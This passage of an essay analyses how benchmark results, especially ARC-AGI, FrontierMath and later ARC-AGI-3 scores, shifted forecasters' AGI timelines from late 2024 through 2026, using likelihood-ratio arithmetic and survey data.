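Chollet did not draw that conclusion. The same report describes ARC-AGI as a research tool for directing attention to unsolved problems, not an "acid test" for AGI. The argument has two gaps. The ability to find rules in small coloured grids may not carry over to law or biology, where the relevant facts are scattered and nobody has arranged them into examples. Abstraction may also be only one of several missing abilities.

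Readers of Stein-Perlman's LessWrong post on o3 named many other obstacles to AGI. One asked whether the model could find the kitchen in a strange house and make coffee, or at least direct a robot to do it. The same reader asked whether it could design a useful machine and improve it after watching it run, keep a business profitable for years, learn from its mistakes while in use, and notice when someone was conning it. Another thought the main obstacle was reliability, because few jobs can be done by a worker that fails often and doesn't notice. These readers' doubts about AGI did not depend on ARC puzzles, so o3's score gave them little reason to change their forecasts.

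A different reader answered that human labour can keep its value in the long run only if AI research hits a wall somewhere, and that o3 had ruled out a small number of places where the wall might have been. How much this matters depends on where a forecaster expected the wall. Suppose two people each think there is a 50% chance of a wall that will hold AI back for decades. The first considers ten abilities equally likely to be the problem, and the second puts 80% of the probability on abstraction. If o3 rules out a wall at abstraction, the first person's chance of a wall falls from 50% to 47%:

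(50% × 0.9) / (50% × 0.9 + 50%) = 47%.

For the second person, 0.2 replaces 0.9 and the chance falls to 17%.

o3 did not settle the question, of course. If the second person thinks its score was half as likely with a wall at abstraction as without one, the chance of a wall falls to 38%. This is still four times the first person's change. It explains why tobycrisford, who had relied on Chollet's argument, could reasonably change their mind more than Hawk.Yang, who was waiting for permanent memory and long-term planning.

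A person in the second position can't justify keeping their old forecast date by naming another obstacle unless they had already given that obstacle some weight. Before the result, they attributed only a fifth of their doubt to everything other than abstraction.

### FrontierMath and the other results of the day

People who heard about the ARC-AGI score in December 2024 probably heard about several other scores too. According to *o3, Oh My*, o3 solved 71.7% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and 87.7% of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which o1 had scored 78%. The biggest surprise was FrontierMath, where the top score rose from 2% to 25% about a year earlier than Besiroglu's median forecast. The mathematician Terence Tao had thought the problems would resist AI for at least several years.

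For some forecasters, the FrontierMath result was more important than the ARC-AGI result. ARC puzzles are easy for most people, while FrontierMath problems can take an expert hours or days. Forecasters who expect AGI to arrive once AI can speed up research should probably give more weight to FrontierMath, while those who think the main difficulty is learning from a few examples should give more weight to ARC-AGI.

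The FrontierMath score also had weaknesses. About a quarter of the problems are at the level of hard undergraduate competitions, half need graduate-level knowledge, and the rest resemble research problems. A score of 25% could come from the easiest quarter alone, though Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI said that o3 had solved problems at all three levels. Epoch AI acknowledges that a solver can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument, without working through the full mathematics.

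A more serious problem emerged after the announcement. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 core problems. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI was setting aside. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* quotes a statement that OpenAI had agreed, though only verbally, not to train on the material.

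When Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%, according to TechRepublic's article *OpenAI's o3*. The highest score Epoch later recorded for o3 was close to 19%. Neither figure refutes the December claim, because the released o3 was a different model. Forecasters in December could not have known any of this, but they did know that OpenAI had measured the score itself, whereas ARC Prize had verified the result on its own benchmark.

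Even two flawless results would not count as two independent pieces of evidence. If A is the ARC-AGI score and B the FrontierMath score, the likelihood ratio for both together is

[P(A | near) / P(A | far)] × [P(B | A, near) / P(B | A, far)].

The second fraction is for the FrontierMath score, given that the forecaster already knows the ARC-AGI score. Suppose each result would justify a ratio of 2 by itself. Multiplying them gives 4, which raises a forecast from 45% to 77%. But a model that has done well on one reasoning test will probably do well on another, whether AGI is near or far. If that reduces the second fraction to 1.2, the combined ratio is 2.4 and the forecast rises only to 66%. Using 4 instead would add 11 percentage points by counting the same improvement twice.

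Researchers had evidence of such overlap before o3. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) analysed 77 open models on standard tests. A single number for each model, a kind of general capability score, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in their results. Later studies of newer models found similar overlap. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten tests. Epoch AI compared how 17 tests rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Between tests of different kinds of skill, the median was still 0.68.

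These figures probably exaggerate how redundant the o3 results were. The samples mix weak models with strong ones, and a much stronger model tends to do better on everything, so correlations among models of similar strength could be lower. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a smaller second pattern, in which some models did well at tasks that require many actions but poorly at vision and mathematics. In the 2024 analysis, the second pattern was an emphasis on mathematics and programming. o3's announced results were concentrated in those areas and in puzzles, so they could reflect an unusually large gain in one kind of reasoning and a smaller gain in general capability.

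Overlapping results can still help by making some explanations less likely. Practice on ARC puzzles alone would not have raised o3's FrontierMath score so sharply, so the mathematics result made practice a less likely explanation for the puzzle score. In the second illustration, this would move the ratio from 1.67 back towards 3, but not all the way, because heavy compute could have raised both scores.

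The overlap also means that nobody can say exactly how much of an update was due to ARC-AGI. The combined ratio is 2.4 whichever result a forecaster hears about first, but the first result gets a ratio of 2 and the second gets 1.2. Splitting the credit equally gives each a ratio of about 1.55, the square root of 2.4.

### A survey that was open when o3 appeared

The best numerical evidence on how forecasters connect test scores with AGI comes from a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the survey's design and early results. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people predicted the best scores at the end of 2025 on five tests, which did not include ARC-AGI, along with AI companies' revenue and several other measures.

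The survey also asked when there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2030. The respondents were an unusual group, recruited mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media. About 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and three quarters put the chance that HLMI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%.

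| Test | Best score before o3 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is an expert's reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

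AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 people on the leaderboard who made their forecasts before o3 and 275 who made them afterwards. The later group generally expected higher scores. On FrontierMath, o3 scored 24% before the end of 2024, already above the earlier group's median forecast for the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts the earlier median about 30% below the eventual result and the later one about 10% above it. These must be percentage points, because the eventual result was about 41%, and a median 30% lower in relative terms would have been about 29%, which is above o3's score. The median therefore rose about 40 points, from about 11% to about 51%, when a rise of about 30 points would have matched the result.

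On this test, then, the later forecasts were much more accurate than the earlier ones but went somewhat too far. In Epoch AI's analysis, the writer admits to overreacting to o3 too, and to thinking as late as May 2025 that a FrontierMath score of 75% by the end of the year was a reasonable forecast. Different people answered before and after the announcement, so some of the difference between the two sets of forecasts may come from who answered.

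None of this shows how far o3 moved their AGI dates. AI Digest published before-and-after comparisons for test scores, revenue, risk levels and public concern, but not for the HLMI question.

In the survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 also tended to predict higher test scores for 2025. If they gave early dates only because they expected faster progress on tests, checking the scores a year later would help to show whose dates were better. The two groups predicted the scores about equally well. On the five tests, people with dates up to 2030 had an average accuracy score of −0.014 and people with later dates had +0.059, on a scale where individual results ran from about −6 to 2. A difference at least this large would arise by chance 39% of the time.

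AI Futures Project notes that, since the group was about right on test scores, a naive reading would put the world on track for HLMI in 2030. That reading is naive because people who forecast later dates could claim the same support. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Erdil. Erdil expects AGI much later than Lifland does, but they disagree more about how much test scores reveal about the distance to AGI than about how fast the scores will rise. For someone with Erdil's view, o3's results had a likelihood ratio close to 1, however surprising they were.

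AI companies' revenue is evidence against the idea that test scores rise without much practical effect. The survey's median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error arose because the question supplied an outdated starting figure. Revenue is only distantly related to HLMI, but customers were evidently finding more use for the models than even this optimistic group had expected.

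### Too little or too much?

The case that forecasters moved too little starts from the small likelihood ratio their changes imply. Metaculus' probability of general AI before 2030 rose from about 39% to about 48% in the two months after the announcement, which implies a ratio of 1.44. That includes the effect of DeepSeek R1, Stargate and all other news from those weeks, so o3's share must have been smaller. Defending a ratio such as 1.2 for o3 requires thinking that its results were almost as likely if AGI is far away as if it is near.

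Many people who expected a distant AGI had not talked that way. Binksmith and colleagues recall wide discussion in late 2024 of whether AI progress was hitting a wall. Anyone who took that possibility seriously should have been surprised by large gains on puzzles, mathematics, science and programming only three months after o1. If those gains had a 40% chance of occurring if AGI was near and a 20% chance if it was distant, the likelihood ratio is 2, and a 45% forecast of near AGI should rise to 62%. OpenAI also said o3 came from more of the kind of training behind o1, which pointed to further progress.

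However, new models regularly beat supposedly difficult tests, and would do so whether or not AGI is near. A reader of Stein-Perlman's post asked why this occasion was a bigger deal than the last several. The reader suspected that o3 was using brute force on an enormous scale, which works only where problems are precisely stated and answers are easy to check. FrontierMath suits such a method, and ARC-AGI-1 had already proved partly vulnerable to it. The reader also observed that o1 was far ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mathematics but not much better at other things.

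OpenAI also chose which results to present. A company with dozens of tests to choose from will usually have something impressive to announce, whether AGI is five years away or fifty. No outsider could yet try o3 on ordinary work, where a failure would have been informative. On this view, the likelihood ratio was barely above 1, and a forecaster who moved by a whole year gave a good product launch too much weight as evidence about AGI.

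The second case is persuasive about the ARC-AGI score alone, and about any definition of AGI that requires a robot. It is less convincing about the announcement as a whole. Brute force is a poor explanation for gains across so many tests, and ARC Prize had checked its result independently. FrontierMath's problems were unpublished, and Besiroglu, who knew them well, had still been wrong by a year. A ratio between 1.2 and 2 seems defensible for everything OpenAI announced, which would raise a 45% forecast to between 50% and 62%. If ARC-AGI supplied half of that evidence, its ratio is between 1.1 and 1.4, enough to raise the same forecast by 2 to 9 points.

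The crowd's small movement fits the lower end of that range, but it doesn't follow that each forecaster reacted sensibly. The median can stay almost the same whether a few people who had relied on the abstraction argument change their minds completely or fail to change them when they should.

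## Later ARC-AGI results and the forecasts of 2025 and 2026

After o3, ARC Prize twice released a version of ARC-AGI on which the best models scored poorly, and both times models reached high scores within about a year. AGI forecasts mostly changed in response to other evidence. In the second half of 2025, forecasters predicted later dates because reasoning models were disappointing at everyday work. In 2026 they predicted earlier dates because of coding agents, AI companies' revenue and the length of the tasks that models could complete. The main exception was in September 2026, when some people did cite a score on ARC-AGI-3.

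### A harder test and a different o3

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025, three months after the o3 announcement. Its puzzles look like the old ones, but they target weaknesses that ARC Prize (2025) had found in reasoning models. These models struggled to treat a shape as a symbol, to apply several rules that affect one another, and to apply a rule differently depending on context. The organisers also dropped every task that entrants to the 2020 contest had solved, since brute-force search could solve those.

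More than 400 people tried the new puzzles in person, and ARC Prize kept only tasks that at least two of them had solved within two attempts. Its leaderboard therefore lists the "human panel" at 100%. The average participant solved 60%, so a model that scores 60% is about level with an ordinary person, even though it appears far behind the human panel on the leaderboard.

Three weeks later OpenAI released o3 to customers. This was a different model from o3-preview. It could read images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and given it less computation per question. ARC Prize ran it on both tests.

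| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | about 4% (estimate) |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | up to 15% to 20% (estimate) |
| Released o3, low effort | 41% | 1.9% |
| Released o3, medium effort | 53% | 2.9% |
| Average person | 64% | 60% |

The estimates for o3-preview come from the launch announcement and rely on the ARC-AGI-1 tasks that ARC Prize carried over into the new test. The 53% is slightly too low, because the model returned no answer for 7 of the 100 tasks and ARC Prize counted those as wrong. At high effort it answered only 37 of the 100. It got 82% of those right, but the tasks it finished tended to be the easy ones, so ARC Prize left that run off the leaderboard.

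The product on sale was weaker than the model in the demonstration, and neither could do puzzles that ordinary people solve more than half the time. Both facts gave anyone who had moved their AGI date earlier because of the December score a reason to reconsider, but it is hard to find anyone who publicly moved it later again. People who already thought AGI was distant cited the 3% score as further support, but they had not moved their dates earlier in the first place.

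A partial reversal would have been reasonable. The earlier illustration with two explanations for o3's score, a real ability to adapt and practice with heavy compute, took a forecast of AGI by some chosen year from 45% to 58%. Suppose a score of about 3% on ARC-AGI-2 is half as likely if the first explanation is right as it is if the second is right. The likelihood ratio for the two results together is then

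(30% × 0.5 + 20%) / (10% × 0.5 + 20%) = 1.4,

and the forecast comes down to 53%, which gives back about a third of the rise. A forecaster who had heeded Chollet's warning in December about the new test had less to give back.

### Why dates moved later in the second half of 2025

The median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved from April 2030 in February 2025 to November 2033 in January 2026. In a review recorded that January, Wiblin attributed the delay mainly to reasoning skills not transferring.

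The companies had trained reasoning models on problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly mathematics and programming. Many people in the industry hoped that the skill would spread to messier work, as had happened when earlier models, trained to follow instructions on a limited range of requests, became helpful with almost any request. The reasoning models got much better at mathematics, logic and code, but still couldn't reliably book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that he had seen such transfer as one plausible route to very fast progress, and that he moved his forecast later when it didn't happen.

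One argument from December 2024 was that the date of AGI depends on how much useful work a computer can check. Experience in 2025 suggested that computers can't check a good deal of that work, or at least that training on checkable tasks isn't enough to teach models the rest.

A second reason was continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job. A new employee usually gets much better over the first few months, while a model soon stops improving at its assigned work. Wiblin saw little visible progress on this in 2025. He quotes Patel's remark that models were becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but that their usefulness was growing at the slower rate expected by people with long timelines.

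Some forecasters also found a fault in their own models. AI 2027 had not accounted for improvements in AI getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and correcting this moved its dates one to two years later. Rising inference costs also worried people, though Wiblin later withdrew much of his argument about them.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. Some media outlets took it as proof that AI progress had more or less stopped, a view Wiblin calls completely misguided. The model was in line with the existing trend, but it was still evidence against early AGI dates for forecasters who had thought a leap above the trend quite likely.

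Greenblatt was in that position, and Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) quantifies the change in his forecast. His milestone is AI that can do all AI research and development without people.

| Full automation of AI research | His view at the start of 2025 | His view after GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| From 2029 to the end of 2032 | 25% | 30% |
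| Later or never | 50% | 55% |

The probability of the earliest outcome nearly halved, from 1 in 3 to about 1 in 6. Half of the lost probability moved to the next four years, so the change was mainly a loss of confidence in very early dates.

Greenblatt bases his reasoning on METR's time horizons for programming tasks. At the start of 2025 he thought companies might scale up reinforcement learning fast enough for horizons to reach eight hours by August, but that didn't happen. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and roughly 210 days over the longer record. He thought the faster pace could be a one-time jump from the released version of o3, with ordinary progress since.

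He expected a doubling about every 170 days from then on. At that rate, models would take four years, or between eight and nine doublings, to be able to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability, the point at which he thought AI might start to speed up research substantially. Reaching that point by the start of 2028 would require a doubling every 96 days, and he gave that about a 25% chance. Once models reached it, he expected perhaps two more years to pass before AI could do all the engineering work, because test tasks are tidier than real ones. He expected a further delay before it could do the rest of the research.

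o3 does appear in this account, then, but as a point on METR's graph. Greenblatt doesn't use its ARC-AGI scores at all.

Kokotajlo disagreed with Greenblatt on two points, which could put their forecasts years apart even though they were looking at the same graph. Kokotajlo gave about a 35% chance that horizons would grow twice as fast as Greenblatt expected, while Greenblatt gave 10% to 15%. Kokotajlo's reason was that each further doubling might get easier as models become more general. He also expected a smaller gap between month-long test tasks and full automation of the engineering.

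A reader asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into GPT-5, since OpenAI might have designed it to be cheap to run rather than as strong as possible. That is a fair point about GPT-5, but Greenblatt based his argument on the trend across the year's models. Another reader made the stronger objection that METR's tasks and SWE-bench cover only a narrow part of software engineering, so a forecast based on them depends on how well they represent the rest. Earlier inferences from ARC-AGI had the same problem.

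### From 3% to 85% on ARC-AGI-2

While forecasters were moving to later dates, models began to solve ARC-AGI-2. Its public contest closed on 3 November 2025, and Chollet and colleagues report that the best of 1,455 teams had reached 24% on the private tasks, at 20 cents per task. Commercial models, which were not bound by the contest's limit on computing costs, soon scored much higher. In December OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at its highest reasoning setting, at $1.90 per task. Early in 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 85%, well above the average person's score.

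Some of the fastest gains came from software that companies wrapped around existing models. The start-up Poetiq scored 75% on ARC-AGI-2's public tasks with GPT-5.2 by changing the prompts and adding its own code to direct the model's work. Scores on public tasks are less reliable than scores on hidden ones. The Decoder reported the result in a late-December update to *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). The headline reflects a common view that companies had set out to do well on ARC-AGI-2 and had succeeded. Signs that Gemini 3 had seen a lot of ARC data support that view.

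The rise from 3% to 85% took about ten months and was larger than the one that made o3 famous, but AGI forecasts barely changed in response. The Metaculus median for general AI moved only a few months in each direction during the steepest part of the climb and ended up much later than it had been a year before, when no model could do these puzzles.

Forecasters had some reason not to react strongly. o3 had leapt ahead on one ARC test, but it failed the next one and remained poor at ordinary office work. This made a second such leap more plausible even if AGI was far off, so its likelihood ratio should have been closer to 1. By then, many forecasters also expected models to beat new tests quickly, so their forecasts already reflected part of the news.

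The ARC results may still have been useful to forecasters. The Decoder has pointed out that the tests reflected earlier turning points, with reasoning models standing out on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 scores showing both their progress and the effect of supporting software that programming tools later adopted. ARC-AGI-2 scores also climbed around the time that coding agents arrived and changed many people's minds. A forecaster who had moved to an earlier date in December 2025 because of the puzzles would have been a few months ahead of most others. But puzzle scores and coding agents probably both improved because of more reinforcement learning on stronger models, and anyone who tried the agents that month could see the improvement directly.

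### Coding agents, revenue and task lengths

Opinion was already turning again as Wiblin finished his January review, which explained why people expected AGI later. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy had dismissed AI agents as slop and thought they were a decade away from working. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. In July 2026 Wiblin attributed the change to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which programmers could leave alone with a substantial project.

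Models had become less likely to go wrong at each step of a long job, though as far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had solved continual learning in the meantime. As with copying the cells of a grid, a model that gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time finishes the whole job 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 90% of the time. A modest gain in reliability can therefore turn an agent that is too unreliable to be useful into one that people use every day. That agents improved without continual learning also suggests that some forecasters had been too sure, in 2025, about which missing ability was holding AI back.

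Wiblin reviewed seven pieces of evidence from the first half of 2026, and no ARC-AGI result is among them.

| Evidence | Effect on his AGI date |
|---|---|
| Useful agents, about a year before he expected them | Earlier |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, above $50 billion a year and growing very fast | Earlier |
| Anthropic's report that AI was speeding up its own research | Earlier |
| A sudden jump in ability with Anthropic's large Mythos model | Earlier |
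| Lower inference costs than he had thought | Earlier |
| METR's time horizons, doubling every four months | None, since he expected it |
| OpenAI's disproof of a well-known conjecture in geometry | Unclear |
| AI's poor performance at running businesses | Later |

Overall, he moved his forecast about a year earlier, which he thought was typical of people who follow the subject closely. In January he would have been shocked to see fully automated AI research in 2027, but he found it plausible by 2029 or 2030. By July he could imagine it in 2027 and found it plausible in 2028.

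A doubling every four months multiplies the horizon by eight in a year, whereas the 170-day doubling time Greenblatt predicted would have multiplied it by about 4.4. Progress on his chosen measure had therefore been faster than he predicted, but slower than the 96-day doubling time that would extend the horizon to month-long tasks by 2028.

Wiblin cautioned against reading too much into METR's graph. Its tasks are well specified and come from the field AI companies work on hardest, and the people who set the human times were new to the code. Success also varies widely between tasks at a model's 50% horizon. METR's rule of thumb is that the model will always complete about a third of them, sometimes complete another third, and never complete the rest.

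Wiblin gave more weight than most to experiments that tested AI on messy work. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put models in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's AI manager hired two baristas, arranged electricity and dealt with Swedish officials, but it also invented a floor plan for a permit application and bought 120 eggs when the kitchen had no way to cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. On AA-Briefcase, a test that uses month-long office assignments, the best model met every requirement in about 3% of cases. Wiblin wrote that he would revise his views substantially if the shops started to make a profit.

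Some forum readers had been asking for these kinds of evidence since the o3 debate, but they are slow and expensive to collect, and there is no agreed way to score them. ARC-AGI results are faster and cheaper to collect and come with an agreed score, which may partly explain why they attract so much attention even though forecasters give them much less weight.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the scoring of it

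ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to experiment, work out the goal and how the game behaves, and plan how to reach the end. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% at launch. The organisers offered $2 million in prizes.

That same month Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works on AI governance for the American government, wrote in a personal capacity that there were no longer strong quantitative indicators against transformative AI arriving soon. A score below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that untrained people can finish, looked like such an indicator. Newer models did no better at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The organisers reviewed 160 recordings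 of play and found that the models often identified the effect of a single move correctly but represented the game as a whole incorrectly.

These low scores were partly due to the scoring method. ARC-AGI-3 divides the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the player took, then squares the result, so a model that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline to finish a level scores 1% on it. The baseline was at first set by the second-best person on each level, whose performance was exceptional and sometimes lucky. In *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize acknowledged that this let luck affect a score meant to measure reasoning, and changed the baseline to the median number of actions among people who completed the level.

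The change affects comparisons between scores from before and after it. If the second-best player needed 10 actions on a level and the median player needed 15, a model that needed 30 would go from (10/30)², or 11%, to (15/30)², or 25%, without playing any better. But the new baseline can't account for the rise from GPT-5.5's 0.43% to the 62.7% that GPT-6 Astra scored in September. On its own, it would produce that rise only if the median player needed about twelve times as many actions as the second-best player.

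| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| 17 October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| 5 November 2026 | Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |

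Most of these figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*. A high score on one version of ARC-AGI guarantees little about the next. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, solves 82% of ARC-AGI-2 and almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3, much as o3 did well on the first version and failed the second. Anyone who took mastery of ARC-AGI-2 as proof of a general ability to handle novelty would have been wrong about several models, though not for long about the strongest ones, since GPT-6 Astra came only eight weeks after GPT-5.6.

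Astra has two scores because ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it can see, use and remember between steps. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The other harness uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and to condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's features. With those features, the model scored 96.7% even when the testers turned its reasoning effort off.

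Much of the coverage compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says TNW's own launch story made this mistake. The like-for-like jump is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large. The later scores close to 100% in the table probably also depend on the companies' own features, since ARC Prize lists Astra's higher figure.

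Which score a forecaster should use depends on the question. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI ought to solve the games under the standard conditions, and those are the right ones for comparing companies. But people who play the games remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so the second harness is arguably closer to the human conditions. It also uses features that any paying developer can switch on. The higher score is therefore more relevant to predicting what AI will soon do in practice. The choice of harness also affects models from companies other than OpenAI. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% with the standard harness but cleared every level with one that Nvidia built.

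The organisers themselves had wrongly predicted that even when models learned to finish the games, they would need many more actions than people do. With OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model understood how a game worked, it played about as efficiently as a person or better. This matters more than the headline score because in 2019 Chollet had defined intelligence as learning from little experience.

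### Who moved after Astra

In February, Chollet had expected models to master ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, but they did so less than six months after its launch. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), he said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought his AGI forecast forward. As with o3, his forecast is the one most clearly tied to ARC-AGI results.

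The consultancy Forrester went further in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, which uses ARC-AGI-3's move from unsolvable to solved in six months as part of its case that the first stage of AGI is here. Forrester had earlier forecast that stage for between 2026 and 2030. But its "competent AGI" works within a specific domain, under close supervision, on related tasks that last several days. This description doesn't require playing unfamiliar games, and coding agents arguably met it before Astra existed. The test result seems to have prompted Forrester's announcement more than it supported it.

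At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that he left users to judge whether Astra met the definition. ARC Prize did not endorse his view. It called Astra a step change and a milestone, but repeated its statement from the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that mastering the test would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, which most real-world situations lack. Knoop wrote that the evidence for calling Astra AGI was lacking.

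Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was more positive about Astra than he had been about o3. ARC Prize had found that Astra described each game in a compact notation of its own, with symbols for objects, rules and planned moves. Marcus felt vindicated by this, because he has argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world. He still denied that the score proved AGI, expected many problems with open-ended tasks, and thought the main unknown was the new ability's robustness. His doubts in September 2026 resembled those others had raised in December 2024, before models had mastered two more versions of the test.

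Whether the wider crowd moved because of Astra is impossible to tell, because the latest Metaculus median may be older than the model.

### How definitions spread the newest forecasts

The most recent forecasts run from "already here" to the middle of the century.

| Forecaster | Made in | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester | 2026, after Astra | AI works competently in one domain under close supervision | Arrived |
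| Wiblin | July 2026 | AI does all AI research and development | Plausible in 2028 |
| Chollet | March 2026, since moved earlier | AI learns new skills as efficiently as people | 2030 |
| Metaculus community | July to October 2026 | One system meets four conditions, including the model car | November 2030 |
| Superforecasters | April and May 2026 | AI beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
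| Experts | April and May 2026 | The same | 2050 |

The last two rows are medians from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, published in June 2026 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The panel's bar is very high, because AI has to outperform a professional who is better than 90% of their colleagues, in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The dates also assume that this happens this century. Anyone who thinks it may take longer, or never happen, would have a later median if their forecast included that possibility.

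The word "every" does much of the work. A milestone of this kind arrives only when AI masters the last and most stubborn occupation. Suppose there are 200 occupations, and that by 2035 AI has a 99% chance of having passed the bar in each. If the chances were independent, the probability that it had passed in all of them would be

0.99²⁰⁰ = 13%.

In reality they aren't independent, because a better model helps in many occupations at once, so the true figure would be higher. But a forecaster could expect AI to transform office work by 2035 and still give this panel a date in the 2040s. The Metaculus criteria are much less demanding in one respect, because they accept single successful demonstrations.

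However, the different definitions can't fully explain why the two dates are almost twenty years apart. Only Metaculus' milestone requires a robot, which should bring the dates closer together. The panel answered before Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra came out, and superforecasters have tended to expect slower AI progress than has occurred. Metaculus forecasters are unusually interested in AI.

Wiblin lists four questions that divide people who expect superintelligence around 2028 from those who think it is 15 to 25 years away, and these account for much of the remaining disagreement. The first is how many different skills AI needs before it can improve itself without help. The second is whether some crucial ability, such as original insight, is out of reach of current training methods. The third is how much training on checkable tasks improves performance on other tasks. The fourth is whether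 automated researchers would speed up progress much while computer chips stay scarce. A new ARC-AGI score provides slight evidence on the second and third questions and hardly any on the other two.
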